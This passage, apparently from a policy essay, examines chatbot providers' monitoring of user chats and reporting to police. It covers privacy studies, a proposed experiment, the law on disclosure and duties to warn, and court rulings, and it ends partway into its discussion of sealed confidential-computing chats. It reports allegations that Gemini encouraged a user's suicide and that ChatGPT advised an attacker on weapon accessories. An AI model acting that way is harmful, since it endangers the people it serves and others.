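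| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot (odds ratio) | Feeling of protection (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account and all data | 1.07 (no detectable difference) | 1.11 (no detectable difference) |
| Chats that are not saved to the history | 0.71 (no detectable difference) | 0.62 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| An extra login step, such as a code by text message | 0.40 | 1.05 (no detectable difference) |
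| Opting out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Deletion did best. The extra login step made people feel just as protected but scored much lower for willingness. Some participants said that someone in distress does not want to wait for a code, and one feared that the login would legally tie the conversation to them. Kwesi and colleagues write that the login step reduced willingness, but their model shows only that it did worse than deletion, so participants may still have preferred a chatbot with the extra step to one without it.

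Participants rated processing on their own device lowest, although it would do more than most of the other controls to keep a conversation from the provider. Many didn't understand it. One thought it meant continuing a chat on another device, and others who understood it expected a less capable chatbot. The ratings therefore show which protections people recognise, and these are often not the ones that would shield them from monitoring. For example, deletion comes too late if a classifier has already flagged the message.

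None of the nine controls concerned monitoring, but some participants raised the subject themselves. One wrote that being too honest about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house". Others worried about courts. Many were thinking of someone close to them, such as a spouse who might pick up their phone, and a reviewer at OpenAI may hardly matter to these participants.

The option to keep their data out of model training made people feel less protected than any other control did, partly because it alerted them to a use of their data they hadn't thought about. A notice that staff read only the most dangerous conversations could have the same effect, because some users would learn from it that staff read any conversations at all.

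In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 people from a representative Dutch panel to imagine consulting a chatbot about conditions such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Those who perceived greater risks were less willing to share personal health information, and those who perceived greater benefits were more willing. This is the best sample in the research on chatbots described here, but the study can't show that perceiving risk makes people share less. People who dislike AI may both rate its risks highly and refuse to talk to it. The risks in the study also went well beyond monitoring.

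### What people do when something reminds them of privacy

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as summarising emails. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing these details, and offered to remove or disguise them. Nine students tried to send sensitive details at least once. Three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged.

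The panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change, and the students weren't risking their own secrets. The study is still useful because these students presumably knew more than most people about how software handles data, but they weren't thinking about it while they worked. Only one of them went on to look for sensitive details that the panel had missed.

In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Some could then edit the transcript, on their own or with help from AI. Editing with AI reduced identifying information without making the answers less useful to the researchers. So people may respond to a privacy prompt by hiding who they are while keeping the substance of their answers.

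The companion-app users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed did much the same without a prompt. Four used fake names, and several withheld photographs. One felt safe sharing any text because she thought nobody could trace it back to her. If monitoring mostly leads users to hide their identities, dangerous messages will still reach the classifier, but the police may have trouble finding who wrote them. A user who has paid by card or signed in with her usual email address is easier to trace than she thinks.

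The experiment closest to the question of monitoring is in Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. Participants had two conversations with a chatbot on different days. The chatbot introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they said, and to the other as a companion that would. In one conversation it asked about loneliness and broken relationships, and in the other about hobbies.

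When people discussed loneliness first, they felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger chatbot than to the companion. When they discussed hobbies first, the two groups did not differ detectably in comfort, and those with the companion enjoyed the conversations more. A lasting record seems to bother people most when they have to reveal something painful right away. But the two chatbots also differed in personality, and only the companion displayed the earlier chat, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Cox and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt but did not examine what they wrote, and neither chatbot mentioned a human reader.

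### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether chatbot users write differently when told that staff may read their conversations or report them to the police. Providers' records would show whether people wrote differently after the reports about Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrests, but it is unclear whether any provider has checked. ChatGPT's growth in 2026 doesn't answer the question, because the number of users would have stayed the same even if everyone who writes to it about suicide in a given week, roughly one user in 700, had written only about other subjects.

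A useful experiment would recruit adults who already discuss personal matters with a chatbot and randomly assign each person to see one of several notices in the chat window.

| Group | Notice | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | The chatbot can make mistakes | What people write when a notice has nothing to do with monitoring |
| B | Software checks conversations for signs of danger | The effect of automated scanning, compared with A |
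| C | The same, and trained staff may read flagged conversations | The effect of a human reader, compared with B |
| D | The same, and staff may tell the police about serious threats to others | The effect of possible referral, compared with C |
| E | The same, with examples of what staff do not report, such as fiction | Whether clear limits restore candour, compared with D |

The chatbot would then ask about things people often hide, such as drinking, debts, past suicidal thoughts and anger at someone they know. To find out what participants leave out, the researchers could have them answer the same questions in an anonymous questionnaire some weeks earlier. If a participant reported heavy drinking in the questionnaire but tells the chatbot that she drinks now and then, she has held something back.

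Researchers already have a way to score the conversations. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort messages by whether they disclosed nothing about the user, something that isn't sensitive, or something sensitive or emotionally vulnerable. The model agreed with human raters 92% of the time on average. The experiment should also count people who close the chat as soon as they read the notice, because they have disclosed the least. Unlike Lucas's experiment, it should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group.

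Asking people after a chat whether they saw a monitoring notice can be unreliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of participants who had seen no label before their chat later said they remembered one. Asking before the chat starts would be more reliable, but it would make people pay more attention to the notice than they would in normal use.

The number of people a study needs depends on how common the sensitive subject is and how large a fall researchers want to detect. Suppose 40% of people who haven't been told their chats are monitored mention something sensitive. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% among those who have been told, and about 2,300 for a fall to 36%. If only 1% would mention thoughts of violence, detecting a fall to 0.9% would take roughly 148,000 people in each group. Only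 a chatbot provider could run a study that large, though a university could run the smallest one.

Ethics limits the design more than money does. Researchers cannot promise group A secrecy, because they will read the conversations themselves and would have to act if a participant described a plan to kill someone. They have to disclose this to every group in an honest consent form. Group A would then know that researchers will read its conversations, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of monitoring.

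Researchers also should not threaten people with police reports that nobody would make, so Notice D is acceptable only where it is true. Some deception is common in this field. Cox and colleagues, for example, saved every message sent to the chatbot that had said it would forget them, although they only counted the words and did not read the messages. That did little harm in a study of loneliness and hobbies, but it would be reckless in a study that invited people to describe crimes, since a court might demand the records.

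A notice that chats are monitored might stop someone from asking for help, so a careful study would exclude anyone who is currently suicidal or violent, have a clinician on call, and stop early if people seemed to be coming to harm. Those exclusions would leave out the people monitoring is meant to find, whose responses matter most.

A provider could avoid part of this problem by showing a truthful notice about monitoring in its chat window to some users, chosen at random, a few months before the rest. Nobody would lose an existing protection, because both groups would be monitored in the same way, under terms they had already accepted. The provider could then publish, for each group, the share of conversations about suicide or violence and how much people revealed in them. Many users would still object to being experimented on without their consent, and someone in danger might see the notice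 and not ask for help. An outside ethics board should therefore approve the notice and the rules for stopping the experiment.

### Why people worry and keep writing

People who call their chats sensitive and then describe their symptoms and debts may have several reasons, and monitoring would affect them differently.

The DuckDuckGo survey indicates that many people don't know how companies treat their conversations. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Tran's participants on average doubted that their chats would stay private. Some people, like the computer science students, know in general how their chats are treated but forget while typing. Most of the users Cao and colleagues interviewed took no steps to protect their privacy, and one blamed impulsiveness, especially in voice conversations with a chatbot.

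Others need an answer more than they worry about someone reading their chats. In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 61% of participants had received mental health care at some point, but only 19% were receiving it at the time. Many knew what it was like to talk to a professional and still used a chatbot. One participant said that people with anxiety need help immediately.

About one in six participants in the same survey were resigned, believing that no control could really protect them. A resigned person may see no point in holding back if they think companies already know everything, but one resigned participant shared only what everyone on the planet could know. A monitoring notice would change little for either of them, since the second was already withholding anything private.

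Finally, people who say they worry about monitoring may not change their behaviour. Telling a researcher that privacy matters is easy, and most people face almost no risk of a referral.

These explanations predict different responses to a notice, a reminder and a choice of chatbot.

| Explanation | After one clear notice | With a reminder while typing | With a choice between the usual chatbot and one that works offline |
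|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Writes less | Little further change | Moves private subjects offline after reading the notice |
| Habit | Little lasting change | Writes less while the reminders continue | Stays with the usual chatbot |
| Need | Little change | Little change | Moves private subjects offline if the answers are good enough |
| Resignation | Little change | Little change | Moves only if she can see for herself that it is offline |
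| No real effect | No change | No change | Uses whichever gives better answers |

The last column matters because the first two don't show whether people keep writing out of need, resignation or indifference. A user who keeps writing about her illness after a clear notice may not mind the reviewers, or she may mind them very much and have nowhere else to ask. If she switches as soon as she has an equally good private alternative, she did mind. A provider that saw only her unchanged conversations would wrongly conclude that monitoring had done her no harm.

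## What does the law permit, require and protect?

A user who wants her chats kept private, but has nowhere else to take her questions, depends partly on the law for protection. The law covers what a provider may disclose, what it must disclose, what a speaker can keep out of court, and when her words are a crime. OpenAI may have been free to report the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025 without being required to, and whether prosecutors could have charged her over her words alone is a separate question.

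### What a provider may tell the police

The main American limit on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and data storage in mind. It bars covered providers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with some exceptions. In an emergency, a provider may give contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that reports a user's fiction because it honestly mistakes it for evidence of such an emergency therefore does not break the Act.

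The words "without delay" plainly cover a user who writes that he will shoot his manager tonight, but less clearly cover one who shows a growing interest in gun violence and mentions no date. The looser OpenAI's criteria for referral become, the more the company relies on a broad reading of this exception.

OpenAI might use other exceptions, which Cheon and colleagues list. One applies when users consent. OpenAI could argue that users did so by accepting its terms, though a judge might not treat a click as permission to report them to the police. Another applies when a provider inadvertently obtains contents that appear to concern a crime, but it would be hard to apply to a company that scans for threats.

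The emergency exception also allows disclosure of the contents only to government agencies, which the Act defines as American federal, state and local ones. So it does not clearly allow a provider to tell a stalker's target what he has written about her, even if the warning would help her avoid him. Nor does it clearly allow a report sent directly to the Canadian police, though a company could go through the FBI.

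Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let people send and receive electronic communications, such as email, and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot company arguably processes the text its users send. But the Act protects such text only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage and processing, and the leading companies train their models on consumer chats by default. If the Act does not apply, the provider would need no exception, and little would restrain it apart from its own privacy policy, consumer protection law and state law.

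European users have different protections. OpenAI serves them through an Irish company under Irish law, according to the OpenAI (2026) policy on government requests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each disclosure of personal data, such as protecting someone's life or pursuing the company's legitimate interests. Under the regulation's preamble, those interests include reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases.

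Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, politics and sex life. A company can disclose such data to save a life only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, or if another narrow exception applies. A chat about violent thoughts often also reveals something about the user's mental health. A provider may therefore find it easier to justify giving the police a user's threat than the weeks of conversation about depression around it, although those conversations may show whether the user means it.

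### What a provider must disclose

The clearest reporting duty in American law concerns child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent material of this kind on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The duty applies regardless of how old the material is or whether a child is in immediate danger. The statute defines providers by the same categories of service as the Stored Communications Act, so there is the same doubt about whether it covers chatbots, but OpenAI reports such material anyway.

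OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The reports do not represent that many offenders. OpenAI explained in an earlier publication that several reports can concern the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

Providers must also obey valid legal demands. Under OpenAI's policy, American police need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get details such as a user's name and payment records, and a warrant or its equivalent to get the chats. The company tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. If police ask it to preserve data, it keeps the data for 90 days and can extend this by another 90, so a chat may still exist after the user deletes it.

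The table shows how many government requests OpenAI reported receiving in late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026. It excludes American national security demands, which the law allows companies to report only in broad ranges.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for chats and files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
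| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for chats and files grew elevenfold in eighteen months. The police are evidently learning that a suspect's chatbot history is worth asking for.

These figures probably do not include proactive referrals to police. OpenAI does not say so outright, but it defines the request figures as requests received from agencies, and a referral begins with the company. Reports of child abuse material go to a different recipient under a different law. So if OpenAI reported a user to police for threatening his manager, he would appear in neither count unless the police returned with a warrant for the rest of his chats.

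A police officer who claims an emergency must explain to OpenAI what the emergency is, why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would help. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in one of ten such cases. When OpenAI decides on its own to send a chat to the police, nobody outside the company checks its reasons first.

### New duties since Tumbler Ridge

At the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, no clear Canadian law required AI companies to alert the police (Giansante, 2026, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*). The government responded in June by introducing *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which is not yet law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony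 left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, but it would not oblige companies to call the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is low because it requires neither a named target nor an imminent attack, and it would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge user. The guidelines would not be binding, but a judge in a negligence case could treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

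Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for referrals, how many referrals they made and which police forces received them. The Commission, but not the public, would learn the circumstances of each referral. The disclosures would show how often companies report users in Canada, which outsiders cannot now find out. Because the bill would not require companies to report what the police found, the error rate would remain unknown.

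Another clause would require more than most companies do now. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. Copilot already does something similar. The clause makes no exception for users whom the conversation is helping. It also seems to conflict with the bill's assurance that companies need not proactively search for harmful content, since a chatbot can hardly interrupt such messages unless software checks every message.

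An advocacy group argues in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that the bill's vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor chats more and report more to the police. The penalties would not directly punish a company for ignoring a guideline, which weakens the argument, but cautious company lawyers may still prefer to report. The government's legal assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

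In 2021, the Canadian government proposed proactive monitoring of platforms and compulsory reports to the police, and critics warned of over-reporting and the surveillance of lawful speech (Geist, 2026). Some supporters of regulation still share that worry. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants binding rules on how companies design chatbots, but rejects a simple duty to monitor private conversations and report them. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), law professor Emily Laidlaw calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

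American states have mostly legislated about harm to the users themselves. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and these laws overwhelmingly concern emotional dependence, self-harm and delusions, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Several of the laws let individuals sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). From July 2027, a California law will require companies to report how many times they refer users to crisis services each year, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The counts must leave out anything that identifies users. They will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

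Some proposals would bring a human moderator into the conversation. A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill under which a chatbot would stop answering after a credible sign of crisis until a moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. A user in despair late at night might then get no reply while waiting for the moderator.

Violence against others gets less attention, though Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has a column for harm to others, in which it marks a Michigan bill that has passed one chamber. Such a provision may concern what a chatbot encourages people to do rather than what its owner must tell the police.

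In the European Union, AI companies may already have a duty to report threats. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information that users supply, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of a likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether a chat history counts as hosted information is debatable, because legislators had social networks and file storage in mind. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so Article 18 would apply only to what a company happened to find.

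### Suing a company for staying silent

Victims are suing without waiting for legislatures to act. OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack, though JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) notes that it is uncertain whether the company had a duty to do so. British Columbia has sued in California, as has Jane Doe, who says OpenAI ignored signs that her stalker was dangerous.

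A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the company owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. The duty is the hardest to establish. *Tarasoff* imposed one only on therapists, and the Supreme Court of California soon limited it. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him and he killed a child, but the court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

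That rule would help OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case if nobody was named in the conversations. It would help much less against Doe, who alleges that the logs contained the names of the people her stalker was targeting. Causation would be hard to prove in both cases, because the police might have achieved little even if OpenAI had alerted them.

Plaintiffs can avoid some of this by arguing that the chatbot itself contributed to the harm. If ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on weapon accessories, as a media investigation claims, OpenAI did more than fail to warn. A suit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas combines both arguments. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the complaint alleges that the chatbot Gemini encouraged him to kill himself, and that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it.

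### Should companies have a duty to warn?

Lior, a law professor, argues for a narrow duty to protect or warn. Under the principle behind *Tarasoff*, someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it may have to act (Fortune, 2026). A company has such knowledge once a classifier has flagged a conversation and a trained reviewer has read it. A negligence rule would let courts ask whether people at the company behaved reasonably, which is easier than deciding whether a language model is a defective product.

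She also thinks the duty would burden companies less than therapists, who must break a professional promise of confidentiality when they warn someone. Tech companies have made no comparable promise. This is her weakest argument, because users' lack of legal protection shows how little the law has done for them, and people who believe they are speaking in confidence may fall silent whether or not a statute protects what they say.

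Giansante adds that banks must report suspected money laundering, and that health professionals also have reporting duties, because nobody should trust an institution to set its own threshold when public safety is at stake. The comparison with banks also weakens her argument. American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports, partly because they risk fines for under-reporting but face few consequences for over-reporting.

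Lior recognizes several difficulties with a duty to protect. Even therapists predict violence badly, and reviewers know less about a user than a therapist does about a patient. Many threats have no identifiable target, so it is unclear whom the company should protect. Companies deal with millions of people, and a broad duty could encourage them to monitor everyone. A company could also stop monitoring, since it cannot be negligent about a threat it never saw, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as a defense.

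Liability would also distort a company's choice of threshold for reporting users. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million if it misses an attacker, while a needless referral costs it $5,000 in staff time (both figures are invented). It would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of attacking. Near that threshold, it would report about 2,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. The threshold is this low because the company doesn't bear the harm of a needless referral, such as a visit from armed police.

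A legislature could correct this by protecting companies that follow a careful published procedure, whether or not they report, and by letting users sue over reckless reports. A duty to report only concrete threats that a human reviewer has already read would avoid the worst incentives, but it would do little about threats that companies miss.

### Why compulsory scanning could backfire

The United States could go further and order companies to search every chat for threats. That might make it harder to convict the people they find, because the Fourth Amendment might then apply to the searches. The amendment restricts searches by the government and generally requires a warrant, which a judge issues only on evidence about a particular person or place. It does not restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. For example, if an airline employee chooses to open a parcel and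 finds drugs, the police can use them as evidence.

The Fourth Amendment also applies to a private company's searches when the company acts for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways counted as government searches where federal regulations required them. Tests that the regulations permitted but did not require also counted, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. The Court still upheld the tests because they served railway safety rather than prosecution. Scanning chats to report people to the police would be harder to defend on that ground.

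If a statute required OpenAI to scan chats for threats, a defendant like Darren Zhou could argue that the government had searched his chats without a warrant and that the court should exclude the results. The first few prosecutions might survive, because courts often admit evidence that officials gathered while honestly relying on a statute. Later prosecutions probably would not survive once a court had struck the statute down.

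Congress avoided this problem in the law on child abuse material. Section 2258A requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to look for it. Courts have generally accepted the resulting evidence because the companies chose to scan. A duty to report threats could also leave searching voluntary, though Lior's negligence duty might make it less clearly so. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have noticed as well as those she did notice, and a company afraid of liability under that rule would face strong legal pressure to search.

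Apart from its effect on accuracy, human review can affect whether police need a warrant. When a private party has already examined something, police may usually examine the same thing without a warrant, but they may not look further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but that no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Sending police only what a company's reviewers have read is therefore legally safer than forwarding an unread archive.

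### When a court wants the chats

So far the user has had little say, even in lawsuits, where courts have treated chatbot logs much like other business records.

In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court in Manhattan ordered the company in December 2025 to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Christakis reports that within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million. Almost all of the chats belonged to people with no part in the dispute. To protect their privacy, the court relied on removing identifying details and limiting who could see the chats. But removing names protects privacy less in a chat than in a spreadsheet, because someone who describes her illness, her town and her divorce may be identifiable without her name.

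Two rulings from February 2026 concern people who used a chatbot to prepare their own cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his defence and sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the man's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that he had no good reason to expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to the authorities.

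In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material from ChatGPT. He applied the work-product doctrine, which protects what people prepare for a lawsuit. A litigant normally loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so in his view using it did not reveal the material to anyone.

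The outcomes may be compatible, because a person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work himself, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. Rakoff treated Anthropic as an outsider that had learned the man's thoughts, while the Michigan judge treated ChatGPT rather like a word processor. Safety monitoring supports Rakoff's view, because staff at an AI company may read a user's conversations and decide whether to call the police, which word processor companies don't normally do.

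Christakis separates this dispute from the wider one. Whether a litigant's own preparation stays protected is unsettled, but no privilege covers the provider's records.

### The case for an AI privilege

In June 2025, after the court in the copyright case had ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He had an interest in the idea, because a privilege would have helped his company resist the order, but it still deserves to be considered on its merits.

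The best precedent for protecting confidential AI conversations is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts. A police officer had seen a therapist after killing a man on duty, and the man's family wanted the notes. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients who feared disclosure would say less, so much of the evidence the privilege withholds would not exist without it. The Court also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence case by case, because patients would then not know in advance whether their words were protected.

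Much of this applies to chatbots. People tell them about symptoms, debts and crimes, some because they cannot afford a professional. Without a privilege for these conversations, a poor person who tells ChatGPT his worst thoughts lacks the right that a psychiatrist's patients have to keep such thoughts out of court.

But a privilege keeps true and relevant facts out of court, so courts grant it sparingly. Those who hear privileged confessions usually have training, a licence and a duty to the person speaking, and ChatGPT has none of these. A therapist's privilege also covers a fairly well-defined activity, while a chatbot privilege could cover anything a billion people type, including a fraudster's drafts. The evidence that chatbot users would stop confiding in them without a privilege is much weaker than Altman's comparison suggests.

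The lawsuits against OpenAI also raise the question of who would control the privilege. If it belonged to the user, the family of someone who had killed himself could presumably waive it and show a jury what the chatbot told him. But after a mass shooting, it would belong to the attacker or her estate, and the victims' families might never see the conversations that OpenAI's staff had read. If the company could claim the privilege, it could hide its own failures.

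A narrower privilege would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only conversations in which someone seeks help with health, legal trouble or a personal crisis, belong only to the user, and not apply when the chatbot's own conduct is at issue. But courts would have to decide which conversations qualify, and users would not always know in advance whether theirs did. The Supreme Court tried to avoid that kind of uncertainty in *Jaffee*.

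A privilege governs evidence in court, so it would not prevent monitoring. Altman's own proposal leaves automated scanning in place. Allowing monitoring but restricting evidence may be an advantage when a user makes threats. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), a patient had told his psychiatrist that he wanted to kill FBI agents. A federal appeals court held that a therapist may warn the authorities about a dangerous patient, but that the privilege can still keep her from testifying against him at his trial. The same rule for chatbots would let OpenAI alert the police to the man who writes about his manager, but stop prosecutors from using the chat to convict him. This would largely provide the separate control over punishment that Cheon and colleagues call for. It would also make convictions harder when the chat is the best evidence of a real plan.

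### Can words typed to a machine be a threat?

Prosecutors can use a chat as evidence of a separate crime, such as stalking. In Carli Heller's case, the messages to Claude are themselves the alleged crime.

Florida's written-threats statute makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill someone or carry out a mass shooting, in a way that lets another person view it. Until 2018, the statute covered only threats sent to the person threatened or to a relative. It now does not require the target to see the threat, or the writer to want anyone to see it. Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could read Heller's messages and did read them.

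The First Amendment protects most violent talk, but not "true threats", which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making such a threat, prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew of a substantial risk that others would regard her words as threatening violence and went ahead anyway.

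A writer who doesn't know she has readers can hardly be reckless about their reaction. If Heller believed her chats were as private as a diary, she has a strong defence, and DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many users don't know staff can read their chats. If she knew that staff read alarming messages and call the police, her position is closer to that of someone who posts a threat on a public page.

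Warning users about monitoring would make it fairer but could also make convictions easier. A notice in the chat window saying that staff may read threats would give users a chance to hold back. It would also help prosecutors prove that anyone who wrote a threat knew a person might see it.

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court explained that banning true threats protects people from the fear of violence, from the disruption that fear causes, and from the possibility that the violence will occur. A message that stays between a woman and a chatbot frightens nobody until the company passes it on. The possibility of violence remains and is the best argument for a charge, but it would equally justify charging someone for writing a paper diary that a burglar found and took to the police.

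Zhou's conviction does not settle whether his messages to ChatGPT were legally threats. He pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide that question, and he had also sent threatening messages to his former girlfriend.

Florida's police have other ways to act on a warning. They can ask a judge for a risk protection order, which takes away a dangerous person's guns for up to a year without a criminal conviction. They can also take someone who appears mentally ill and dangerous for an examination that lasts up to 72 hours. Both are serious intrusions and can follow from a mistaken report. But they depend on whether the person is dangerous now, which officers can investigate, rather than on whether a message typed to an AI was addressed to anybody.

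## Can a chatbot be confidential and still protect people?

The law leaves many of these choices to providers, including whether to build a chatbot whose conversations their own staff cannot read. Meta announced one in May 2026, and OpenAI has previewed a related system for business customers. The main designs differ in what the provider can read, how it can respond to danger, and what the user has to trust.

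| Design | What the provider can read | What it can still do about danger | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Everything, though staff read only some chats | Ban the user, alert family or call the police | The provider's policies and staff |
| Sealed chat | Nothing | Only what the software does inside the chat, such as refusing a request | The hardware, the code and the people who check them |
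| Sealed chat that sends out a safety signal | A category and a severity | Restrict or close the account | The same, plus the rule that triggers the signal |
| Scanning on the user's device | Whatever the scanner reports | Act on those reports | Whoever chooses what the scanner looks for |
| Summaries of many chats | Descriptions of what groups of users do | Fix weaknesses that many users exploit | The software that removes personal details |
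| A model on the user's own computer | Nothing | Nothing | The user's own computer and software |

### How a sealed chat works

Meta's new Incognito Chat is a mode for its chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody can read these conversations, "not even Meta". Unlike other incognito modes, Incognito Chat relies on confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware built so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

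A model has to process a message in readable form to answer it. The most capable models are too large to run on a phone, so this has to happen on a server. Confidential computing confines the readable message to an isolated part of the server, with memory that neither the company's administrators nor the rest of the machine can access.

Suppose the man who imagines attacking his manager types "He won't be laughing on Monday" into Incognito Chat. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the underlying system, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how the chatbot uses it.

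1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see who he is but not what he wrote, while Meta's gateway receives the encrypted message without learning who sent it.
3. Before sending anything private, the phone asks the server's hardware to prove which code is running in the isolated zone. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the code, and the phone compares it with a public log of approved versions. If the two differ, the phone refuses to send the message. This check is called remote attestation.
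4. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the phone and the isolated zone hold.
5. The isolated zone decrypts the message, the model writes an answer, and the zone encrypts the answer for the phone.
6. The zone erases the data from its memory and never writes it to a disk.

Without the third step, users would have to trust Meta, because the company could run a program that answered the same way and kept a copy.

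Users still have to trust AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips, and the experts who inspect the code. According to Christakis and Swire, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days reviewing an earlier feature that summarises messages. It confirmed that the feature stored nothing, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not combining their data.

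Physical access is harder to defend against. Researchers have broken this kind of protection by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Meta is best placed to attempt this because the servers are in its data centres, yet the design is meant to keep Meta out. Meta counts malicious insiders among the threats and defends against them with encrypted memory, guarded buildings and the relay, which stops anyone from steering a chosen user to a tampered machine.

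The public log may not have worked properly at first. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 not set up. TechRepublic adds that this does not show Meta could read the chats. But it weakens the proof, because matching a fingerprint against the log means little if outsiders cannot check the log.

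*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that isolated hardware is currently the only practical way to protect what people send to a model in the cloud. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for a large language model.

### Christakis's Sealed Mode

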